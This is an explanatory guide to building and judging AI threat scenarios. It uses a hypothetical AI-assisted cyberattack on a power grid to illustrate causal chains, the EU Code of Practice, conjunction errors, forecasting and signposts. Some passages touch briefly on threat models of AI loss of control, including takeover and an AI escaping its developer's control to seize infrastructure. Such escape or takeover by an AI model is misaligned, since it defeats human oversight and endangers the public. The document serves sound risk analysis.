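- **Actor:** who or what takes the step.
- **Precondition:** what must already be true.
- **Mechanism:** how this step brings about the next one.
- **Today's evidence:** what people have already observed, and under what conditions.
- **Barrier:** what would stop the step, and who controls it.

A blank entry is useful because it shows where the author is guessing. For example, "The AI takes control of the grid" names an actor but leaves the other four entries blank.

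Safety engineers have two standard ways of finding the steps. In an *event tree*, they start with an event and work forwards, adding a branch wherever a safeguard could work or fail. In a *fault tree*, they start with the harm and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

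Working backwards often turns up routes that a forward story leaves out. In the grid example, the attacker needs a way in, which could be a stolen password or a bribed employee instead of a software flaw. A fault tree joins these alternatives with "or", so a utility that repaired every software flaw could still be attacked. Where the tree joins conditions with "and", the defender needs to remove only one of them.

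These techniques work best when engineers know the parts of a system and how each can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI systems, which people use in open-ended settings and whose internal workings are opaque. Koessler and Schuett think fault and event trees may be too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because those risks also involve interacting economic and political forces. A chain of steps is still worth writing, as long as the author treats it as one route among several.

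### A published pathway for cyberattacks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws chains like this for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and international conflict. This method, called *pathway modelling*, maps the steps from a hazard to a harm without putting numbers on them. For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, draws an example as a flowchart, and marks where protective measures could go.

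In the cyberattack pathway, the hazard is a model with offensive cyber capabilities. A developer builds and releases the model, and a malicious actor uses it for an attack that damages critical infrastructure, disrupts supply chains or worsens international conflict. Developers can reduce the model's dangerous capabilities, defenders can strengthen their systems, and governments or operators can limit the damage after a successful attack. Chin cites the precedent of Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet dates from 2010 and probably involved no modern AI, but it is evidence that an attack on control systems can break physical machinery.

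The electricity regulator would find the placement of measures most useful, because it shows that manual operation belongs to the last group. The pathway is otherwise too coarse for the regulator's decision, because the step "A malicious actor carries out an attack" covers finding a way in, staying hidden and taking control, and different people would have to stop each of these. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one example of how a risk could unfold.

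The pathways for loss of control raise a harder problem for the test of causal specificity. Chin observes that people who warn of a sudden AI takeover usually do not spell out the physical steps. They argue that, given some reasonable assumptions, catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. If they are right, a threat could be real even though nobody can list its later steps. An official deciding whether a company may train such a system could act on that argument alone, and Chin accordingly puts the measures for this risk mainly before the system exists. The argument is of little help in deciding where to put safeguards after release.

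In the gradual version, AI displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer meet their basic needs. The hazard is AI's general ability, which most people want it to have, so Chin expects most of the measures to come later, in how society absorbs the technology.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The companies that build the most advanced models now have a regulatory reason to write scenarios. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2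 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to develop scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and level of detail for each *systemic risk* they identify, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These risks must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must then build on the scenarios to model each risk, using methods that are at least "state of the art", and estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a verbal rating such as "moderate". They report the results to the EU's AI Office.

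The Code is much less definite about what a scenario must contain. Its glossary defines a scenario as one "in which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Its definition of risk modelling mentions pathways, but the Code does not require a scenario to name an actor, a mechanism or a barrier for each step. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, but names no method that qualifies. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which methods would. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers companies a template with sample wording for scenarios, but the Code does not prescribe that wording.

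A thin scenario can weaken the rest of a company's safety work. Under the Code, companies should test a model with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it in the relevant scenario. If the scenario describes an amateur when the real danger is a professional group, the tests will be too easy. A company can also do less testing of a new model if the model counts as "similarly safe" to an older one. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different risk scenario, which is easier to claim when the scenarios are vague.

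The Code asks for more causal detail after an incident, when a company must report the chain of events that led to it, the model's part in it and the root causes. Scenario writers could use this list to write the incident report in advance.

### The grid attack in five steps

The table sets out the regulator's full scenario in general terms, which are enough for a budget decision.

| Step | Actor and precondition | How it leads to the next step | Today's evidence | What would stop it |
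|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable model reaches an attacker | A criminal or state-backed group. The model is free to download, or the developer's checks fail. | The group gains skills it lacked. | The public can already use capable models, and can download some of them. | Checks on users, filters, or a decision not to release the model |
| 2. The attacker finds a usable flaw | The same group. The control system has a weakness that nobody has repaired. | The flaw gives the group a way in. | AI systems can already complete long software tasks on their own. | The utility finds and repairs the flaw first |
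| 3. The intrusion goes unnoticed | The utility's security staff. Their monitoring misses the signs. | The group has time to reach other regions. | The utilities' own security exercises | Better monitoring |
| 4. Control fails in several regions | The attacker. The regions share a weakness or a connection. | Operators can no longer direct the flow of power, and a large area goes dark. | Stuxnet damaged machinery at one site. | Separate systems for each region |
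| 5. Restoration takes days | The grid's engineers. Too few of them can work without the control computers. | The loss grows towards £2 billion. | Timed drills and records of past blackouts | **Manual operation**, spare equipment |

Manual operation, at £40 million, and the store of spare equipment, at £10 million, both act on step five. Neither affects the first four steps, so neither makes an attack less likely. The regulator is not considering any measure for steps three and four. Before settling the budget, it could ask what it would cost to separate the regions' control systems. It can do little about step one, which AI developers and the authorities that oversee them control.

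The evidence for the steps is also uneven. For step two, the Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautions that this does not imply the same independence in other kinds of work. A utility's control system is also messier than a test. For step four, Stuxnet shows that an attack can damage machinery in one plant, but losing control of several regions at once would be a much larger failure. The regulator's engineers would learn most by examining that step, particularly since the harm requires every step to happen.

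Step four leaves out whether the attack damages heavy equipment, and that detail could change the regulator's choice. If the attack disables only the control computers, trained staff can restore power by hand. If it also wrecks heavy equipment, they may have nothing to switch back on until replacements arrive, which makes the spares more valuable. The earlier estimates, that manual operation would prevent £1 billion of the loss and the spares £800 million, both depend on an unstated assumption about this damage.

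### Causal and decorative detail

*Causal detail* affects what happens next, how large the harm is or what would prevent it. *Decorative detail* makes the story easier to picture but changes none of these. To tell them apart, an author can change a detail and see whether anything else in the scenario has to change. The five steps in the grid example would stay the same if the attackers were called the Winter Group and came from a different city, but step four might fail if the regions no longer shared a contractor.

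Names and dates in a scenario usually don't affect what happens, but they can. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a scenario that the US terrorism insurance programme sent to insurers, who had to estimate their losses. A car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. The insurers needed most of these details, because the location and wind determined which insured buildings were contaminated, and the hour affected how many employees were at work.

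The same scenario would be of little use to a police force trying to prevent such an attack, because it gives the amount of caesium but not where the bomber got it or who could have noticed. Which details a scenario needs depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

Carpenter and colleagues recommend "thick" scenarios, meaning ones with rich detail about causes and about what would reduce the harm. They also formally define a counterfactual scenario. In plain terms, the catastrophe must depend on an earlier action by a person or an AI system, and a different action at that point would have prevented it. This is a good test for authors to apply, because a story in which they can't find such a point doesn't show anyone how to avoid the disaster.

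The month could matter in the grid example as well. An attack in January might coincide with high demand and with snow that keeps engineers from reaching substations, so step five would take longer. If that is why the author chose January, the author should explain this in the scenario. Otherwise a reader may treat the month as a prediction, or dismiss the whole scenario when January passes without an attack.

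### Why a coherent, detailed story can still be false

Checking a scenario for contradictions can rule it out but can't show that it will happen, because many incompatible scenarios can each be coherent. Thirteen combinations passed the UK government's first check. Each was a different set of outcomes for the same year, so at most one could be exactly right.

A scenario's causal detail can be wrong in ways the author can't detect by rereading it. The author lists the barriers they know about, but a utility may have others, such as an old relay that cuts off a failing region whatever the computers do. People may also act differently than the scenario assumes. Engineers might disconnect their region as soon as they hear about trouble in the next one, even if the scenario has them waiting. Touzet and colleagues warn that observing a model's output in the lab is unlikely to give certainty about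 how it will behave elsewhere, so a step based on lab evidence may be wrong too. A scenario may also rest on a faulty calculation, as critics have said of the timeline model behind AI 2027.

A complete chain can even be a reason to doubt a story. Shell's "three-miracles" scenario, in which oil stayed plentiful, had no contradictions and stated its conditions clearly. Seeing all of those conditions together gave managers good reason not to expect it.

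## Judging how likely the scenario is

The principle that counted against Shell's "three-miracles" scenario is the *conjunction rule*. Two events together can never be more probable than either one of them: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Whenever attackers steal a password and black out a city, they have stolen a password, so the theft and the blackout together cannot be more likely than the theft. The rule holds whether or not one event helps cause the other.

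Adding an event to a scenario makes the scenario less likely, unless the event was certain to happen anyway. Readers often think the addition makes it more likely, and even professional forecasters make this mistake.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report an experiment with 115 forecasters at an international congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension.

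The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.) The forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one that contains it.

A question about oil produced a smaller gap. The forecasters put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the gap was smaller because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. They also tested 245 students in British Columbia, who put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of such a flood following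 a Californian earthquake at 3.1 per cent.

The researchers suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an outcome would be if its cause occurred than how likely the two are together. A Russian invasion of Poland might well have led to a diplomatic break, and the high probability of a break after an invasion raises people's estimate that both would happen. The link between the two events seems to matter a good deal. When the researchers asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made the same error when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man.

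The test of causal specificity has a drawback, because the explanations that let readers check a scenario can also make it seem more likely than it is.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that much of the error comes from the wording of the questions. Collins reviews his argument in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. The argument centred on a fictional woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. But if researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error largely disappears. Gigerenzer also held that probabilities describe how often things happen over many cases, so they don't apply to a single event.

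Tversky and Kahneman found that people's estimates depend on how a question is worded. When they asked for percentages in the health survey, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The share fell to 25 per cent when they asked for numbers out of 100 men, and to 11 per cent when respondents first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

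The case in which each person sees only one version remained in dispute. Collins describes a later experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups of students about 1,000 women like Linda. Even with this wording, the group asked about feminist bank tellers gave higher numbers than the group asked about bank tellers. Gigerenzer replied that no individual had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this objection to dismissing a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs.

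For scenarios, Kahneman and Tversky's position is stronger, because an official usually reads one detailed story with no plain description of the outcome beside it for comparison. Gigerenzer's work still suggests a remedy. The regulator could ask its advisers to imagine 100 countries with grids like this one and estimate how many would suffer a long blackout, then how many would suffer one in the way the scenario describes. His view of single events is less helpful, since the regulator has one grid and one budget and must act on some opinion about the odds.

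### When a detail should raise the estimate

A new detail can also be a good reason to think an event more likely. Reading about the Californian earthquake reminded students of one way a flood could happen, and a student who had forgotten about earthquakes should now raise her estimate of a flood. But if she puts the chance of an earthquake-driven flood at 3.1 per cent, she has to raise her estimate for any such flood from 2.2 per cent to at least 3.1.

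So the Istanbul experiment shows only that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, not which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who read about Poland may have been misled by the story, or the others may have overlooked a route to a diplomatic break.

Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a motive tends to make an act seem more probable when the motive explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind otherwise. A good threat scenario often has all three qualities. A reader who feels more worried after reading one has reason to raise their estimate of the threat's probability only if the scenario described a route to harm they had missed, rather than making a familiar one easier to picture.

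### The probability of the grid attack

Suppose the regulator's specialists estimate how likely each of the five steps in the grid scenario is, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A capable model reaches an attacker | 80% | 80% |
| 2. The attacker finds a usable flaw | 70% | 56% |
| 3. The intrusion goes unnoticed | 50% | 28% |
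| 4. Control fails in several regions | 60% | 16.8% |
| 5. Restoration takes days | 50% | 8.4% |

None of the steps is unlikely, but the whole chain has a probability of only 8.4 per cent. That is still above the 4 per cent at which manual operation breaks even. At 8.4 per cent, spending £40 million on manual operation would prevent an expected loss of £84 million.

Suppose the author makes the story more vivid by blaming the Winter Group and setting the attack in January. If there is a 30 per cent chance that an attack of this kind would come from that group in that month, the probability of the story falls to 0.084 × 0.3 = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent. An official who compared this figure with the 4 per cent threshold would wrongly turn down the money. Manual operation would help just as much if another group attacked in March, so the event the regulator cares about still has a probability of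 8.4 per cent.

The decision should therefore rest on the class of all events in which the measure would prevent a similar loss, whatever the cause. For manual operation, that includes attacks carried out without AI, since engineers restoring the power don't need to know how the attackers wrote their software. An official deciding whether to restrict access to AI models would need a narrower class.

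Suppose there is a second route to the same blackout, in which a bribed employee lets the attackers in, and the specialists give it a 5 per cent chance. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.084) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.13, or 13 per cent

Adding the two figures would give slightly too much, 13.4 per cent, because it would count the cases in which both routes happen twice.

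Manual operation is worth its extra cost over a store of spare equipment only if the attack is more than 15 per cent likely, so at 13 per cent the regulator should still buy the spares. But the estimate is now close enough to 15 per cent that finding another overlooked route could change the decision.

The chain also helps explain why the two advisers disagree. One thought an attack 10 per cent likely, which is close to the 8.4 per cent result for the first route. The other said 40 per cent. Raising any one step to certainty would at most double the 8.4 per cent, and raising two would increase it to at most 33.6 per cent. The second adviser must therefore disagree about at least three steps or have other routes in mind, and the regulator can ask which.

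### Why a long chain can understate the risk

Multiplying five probabilities makes almost any scenario look unlikely. The result is correct only if the specialists assumed that the earlier steps had happened. An expert on network monitoring, for example, may give an average for all utilities instead of an estimate for the kind that attackers have already managed to enter.

Suppose the regulator doesn't know whether its utilities are well run or badly run, and thinks both are equally likely. Three of the steps depend on which is true.

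| Step | Well run | Badly run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds a usable flaw | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| The intrusion goes unnoticed | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Restoration takes days | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The averages are the same as the figures in the original chain, and multiplying them gives 17.5 per cent. But all three steps happen together 3 per cent of the time if the utilities are well run and 50.4 per cent if they are badly run, an average of 26.7 per cent. With the other two steps included, the chance of the blackout is 12.8 per cent instead of 8.4. Adding the bribed employee, still as an independent route, brings it to about 17 per cent. The regulator should now prefer manual operation to the spares, although the overall estimate for each step is unchanged.

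To avoid this mistake, the regulator can state the condition in its question: "If the attackers have already found a flaw that the utility failed to repair, how likely is the utility to miss the intrusion?" In this example the answer is 59 per cent, because the unrepaired flaw is a sign that the utility is badly run.

Overlooking some of the routes to an outcome causes a similar problem. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability through scenarios tend to think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps is more probable than one that could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. A plan's success is usually the first kind of outcome and its failure the second. A long blackout is a failure of the grid's defences, so a scenario that describes a single chain of events, however well written, will probably leave out a good part of the risk.

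An analyst who responds by listing every route can overestimate the probability of the blackout. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites an experiment in which students forecast terrorism. On average, their estimates for attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by anyone else added up to 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. Psychologists call this the *unpacking effect*. The regulator can check for it by asking for a direct estimate of the blackout's probability and comparing it with the sum of the estimates for each route. If the two are far apart, at least one is wrong, and the specialists should try to find out why before anyone uses either.

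### A trial of the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques partly to prevent errors like these. In one of the best known, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, the analyst draws a table with the rival explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely, and evidence in favour doesn't count. Mandel and colleagues note that the US government's handbook calls the technique "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cites no evidence for this.

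Researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, whom they randomly assigned to two groups. One group had just learned the technique and used it, while the other worked however they liked. Both had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and the language he spoke. This was enough information to calculate the correct answer, so the researchers could measure how far off each estimate was.

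Analysts who used the technique were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate. Their average error was 0.26, compared with 0.21 for analysts who did not use it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guesses scored 0.33.

Both groups also showed a strong unpacking effect. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added to 100 per cent. The totals averaged 154 per cent among the analysts who worked freely and 177 per cent among those who used the technique.

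The researchers corrected this by adjusting each analyst's four numbers as little as possible to make them add up to 100 per cent. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 became 15, 25, 35 and 25. The correction reduced the average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 per cent, and averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of that extra gain.

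The 61 per cent reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averaging pulls every estimate towards the middle. But unlike averaging random numbers, averaging the analysts' answers also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, so the analysts as a group did know something.

The trial was small, and its participants had worked as analysts for only 14 months on average. The problem was also much tidier than real intelligence work, where nobody supplies a complete list of explanations. The technique might do better on a messy problem, although Mandel and colleagues see no compelling reason to expect this. A table of hypotheses could still help a scenario author notice a missed explanation, but the trial doesn't support using the table to decide how likely each explanation is.

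The regulator can apply the correction with little effort. It can ask at least three specialists, separately, for the chances of no serious attack, an attack that causes no blackout, a short blackout and a long one. Then it can adjust each person's figures to add up to 100 per cent and average the figures for each outcome.

### Training people to forecast

Better evidence about training comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community began sponsoring in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of the year. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, each lasting about 45 minutes.

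Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence.

The organisers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes make the score much worse.

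In the first year, people with scenario training did modestly better overall than those with none, and people with probability training did modestly better still. Among volunteers who worked alone, forecasts made midway through a question's open period scored 0.40 on average without training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training (lower is better). Working in a team also helped, and untrained teams scored 0.33 in the same period. The organisers kept probability training for the second year and dropped scenario training.

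*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of probability training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years, compared with volunteers who had no training. The course combined several lessons, so the trial can't show which of them improved the scores.

Chang and colleagues illustrate one of the lessons with the American claim before the 2003 war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 13 per cent of the world's countries and about 17 per cent of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons. Specific evidence could have justified a much higher probability for Iraq, but intelligence analysts did not discuss these starting rates in their assessments.

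The regulator could also begin by counting how often attackers have caused long blackouts worldwide. It would then have to adjust the figure, because most of those attackers lacked today's AI models. For a scenario such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and seizing infrastructure, there are hardly any past cases to count.

The tournaments are also an imperfect guide to AI threats because their questions stayed open for about three months on average, so forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. An author writing about 2035 will have to wait much longer.

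### Whether to give probabilities at all

Some institutions, including the Government Office for Science in its 2026 scenarios, don't assign probabilities to AI scenarios. The office argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. It also expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios or to move from one to another, so giving them percentages that add up to 100 would make no sense. And because the scenarios assume no new UK policy, any probability would apply only to a future without it.

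These are good reasons not to put a number on a whole future, but they don't apply to a well-defined event, such as an attack that blacks out a large area before 2030. Officials who receive five scenarios without likelihoods must still divide their time and money among them, and the division will reflect somebody's private guess about how likely each one is. The office's own report contains some judgements of likelihood, such as that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

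Planners who avoid probabilities often ask for "plausible" scenarios because they believe the word lets people consider more extreme futures than "probable" does. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief with 264 people. Participants studied diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths and British house prices, then gave a high and a low value for each. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and others "surprising" ones.

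"Plausible" and "probable" drew similar answers. For deaths, the ranges did not differ significantly. For house prices, the plausible range was somewhat wider, but the high estimates were about the same. "Surprising" made a much larger difference. The gap between the high and low house prices averaged more than £170,000 with "surprising" and about £100,000 or less with either of the other words.

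The participants were not experts, and they worked alone online for about 20 minutes, whereas a real scenario workshop can last for days. Still, the result suggests that when a planner calls a scenario plausible, many readers will take it to be fairly likely, even if the planner didn't mean that. It also suggests that asking for surprising scenarios is an easy way to get more extreme ones.

Leaving out probabilities has other drawbacks. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) examine what they call possibilistic thinking in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Planners who think this way concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and set aside its likelihood. Montgomery and Nelson see two reasons for its appeal. People tend to round small probabilities down to zero, as American agencies did with warnings before September 2001 that terrorists might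 use aircraft as weapons. Analysts who work with probabilities also tend to stay with outcomes they already know.

But planners who stop asking about likelihood may give too much attention to whichever scenario is most frightening or detailed. Montgomery and Nelson cite an estimate that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it encouraged the government to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. They also blame the American fixation on Iraq's weapons on the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a threat with a 1 per cent chance of being real as a certainty. They conclude that thinking about possibilities is useful when probabilities are unknown or small enough to ignore, as long as planners spread their attention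 over many scenarios.

People disagree most sharply about the likelihood of human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the first in a series of essays for policymakers, points out that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a few decades would make AI a top priority for any society, but argues that nobody can estimate the figure well enough to use it. These numbers also cause unease on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* advises people not to state their probability of catastrophe more precisely than their knowledge allows.

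*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping numerical estimates but giving more than one for each outcome. Lohn uses the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might reasonably say one in three, based on the visible sides. But only one side in six definitely has a star, and as many as four in six could have one. Lohn calls the one in six *belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome. He calls the four in six *plausibility*, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. The difference between belief and plausibility measures ignorance about the outcome.

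Lohn calculates probability as the evidence for an outcome divided by all the evidence, for and against. He applies this method to a study in which one group of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another put it at 25 per cent. Both groups could have thought the evidence for catastrophe was equally weak, at 0.05 per cent. The sceptics would reach 0.1 per cent if they also saw strong evidence against a catastrophe, at about 50 per cent. The worried group would reach 25 per cent if they saw almost no evidence either way. The two groups would then be disagreeing about the evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this is quite what happened, since the groups also gave different arguments for expecting a catastrophe, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it.

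He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the scenario will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These questions are easy to ask, and the answers show whether a figure of 10 per cent is based on a long record or is just a guess.

Combining the experts' answers is harder. Lohn gives an example in which one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another 20 per cent. If both say they know nothing about the remaining probability, their combined belief is 32 per cent. If both instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, one standard formula gives 4.2 per cent and another gives 3 per cent. These results fall on either side of the regulator's 4 per cent threshold, so the choice of formula could decide how it spends £40 million. Lohn acknowledges this weakness and adds that experts may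 be less accurate when estimating belief and plausibility because they have had less practice with them.

Analysts who use the new measures still need to be careful about detail. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also applies to belief functions, the mathematics that Lohn uses. For example, the evidence that the Winter Group will black out the grid in January can't be stronger than the evidence that somebody will black it out at some point.

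For the grid attack, an ordinary probability is probably good enough. Lohn says that break-ins to computer systems are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, and that their causes are understood well enough to reason about. The two extra questions would still help the regulator decide what to do next. If an adviser's belief in a long blackout is above 4 per cent, the case for manual operation over doing nothing is strong on the evidence already in hand. If its plausibility is below 4 per cent, the regulator doesn't need to spend the money. If belief is 2 per cent and plausibility is 30 per cent, the decision depends mostly on what the adviser doesn't know, and spending a few weeks inspecting the control systems may be more useful than making another estimate.

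## Choosing signposts that could show the scenario wrong

The regulator should decide what it would conclude from each possible result before it spends a few weeks inspecting the utility's control systems. Otherwise its advisers can treat almost anything the inspectors find as support for what they already think. If the inspectors find an unrepaired flaw, the adviser who said 40 per cent will call it proof of danger, and the one who said 10 per cent will reply that every large utility has a few.

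A signpost is a dated event that readers can check a scenario against. It becomes a *trigger* when officials decide in advance how to respond to it. Authors usually find it easy to list events that would confirm their scenario. Naming an event whose absence would count against it is harder and often more useful.

### How warning analysts build indicator lists

American intelligence agencies began writing *indicator lists* in about 1948, hoping for early warning of a Soviet attack. An indicator is something a country would probably do before going to war. Analysts start with what any attacker must do, such as moving supplies forward and putting its forces on alert. They add what they know about the country's military doctrine and how it behaved in its last real crisis.

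Even before a major war, only a small share of the actions on a long list will happen, and analysts will detect fewer still. The timing is also unreliable. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May.

By the early 1960s, the US National Indications Center had a list of 123 indicators. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner describe an early attempt to measure how useful these indicators were. They listed seven explanations for hostile Soviet behaviour, ranging from a surprise attack on the United States to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five people with experience of warning work then rated 28 of the indicators against each explanation, from +2 for strong support to −2 for strong evidence against.

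An indicator with the same rating under two explanations can't help anyone choose between them, however alarming it is. Ramsey and Boerner compared the average ratings for eight of the indicators and found very similar patterns for limited war and guerrilla war, so those eight would have been little help in telling which was coming. The pattern for surprise attack was distinct. A sudden shift to softer propaganda was one of the signs that separated all-out war from smaller conflicts, perhaps because the Soviet Union would want its target to relax.

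These ratings were only opinions, and the study did not check them against real wars. But the exercise exposed some vague wording. Many of the raters' disagreements disappeared once they agreed on what the seven explanations meant.

Analysts call how well an indicator distinguishes between explanations its *diagnostic value*. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to ask what they should see if an explanation is true and, if they don't see it, why not. A missing sign counts against the explanation only if the event did not happen. The event may instead be hard to observe, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked.

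Heuer's technique may be more useful for choosing signposts than for estimating likelihood, because it helped the British analysts recognise informative facts but did not improve their probability estimates.

For many AI threats, "AI models keep getting better" is a poor signpost. Almost everyone expects this to happen whether or not a disaster follows, so observing it wouldn't help us tell which future is coming.

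### What a signpost needs

Suppose the regulator's first signpost is "AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure become more common". Its advisers could argue for years about whether this had happened. A better version would be "By 30 June, in a test the regulator has authorised, testers using only publicly available AI models get into the control networks of at least two regions, and staff do not notice within 24 hours."

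This signpost is observable because the testers will know whether they got in and the utilities' records will show whether anyone noticed. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, warns that descriptive indicators need tangible definitions, and asks what a word like "abnormal" means. The phrase "within 24 hours" gives this signpost such a definition.

A signpost can fail only if it has a date, because otherwise a believer can always say the event is still coming. People can grade AI 2027 because it includes many dated claims.

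The regulator should also write the definition down before the test. *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a summary of a CIA technique, suggests that agreed criteria can "depersonalize" disagreements, because people look at a shared list instead of defending their own judgements. It recommends two lists for each hypothesis, one of signs that a development is occurring and one of signs that it is not.

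A signpost must also appear early enough for someone to act on it. If the regulator settles its budget in September, a result in October is too late to influence it. The response takes time too, so if training staff to run the grid by hand takes nine months, one month's warning of an attack is not enough. In slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, only information that arrives more than six months before the event gets the top rating for timeliness.

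Finally, the event must be more likely in one future than in another. The larger the difference, the further the estimate should move.

### How much a signpost should change the estimate

Suppose the specialists think the testers would get in unnoticed in 80 per cent of the futures that lead to the grid attack and in 20 per cent of the others. The estimate before the test is 8.4 per cent, so out of 1,000 grids like this one, 84 would be attacked and 916 would not. The testers would get in unnoticed at 67 of the 84 and 183 of the 916, or 250 in all. The estimate therefore rises to 27 per cent (67 out of 250) if the testers succeed and falls to 2.2 per cent (about 17 out of 750) if they fail.

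The same calculation, known as *Bayes' rule*, can be written with probabilities:

if the testers succeed: (0.084 × 0.8) / (0.084 × 0.8 + 0.916 × 0.2) = 0.27

if they fail: (0.084 × 0.2) / (0.084 × 0.2 + 0.916 × 0.8) = 0.022

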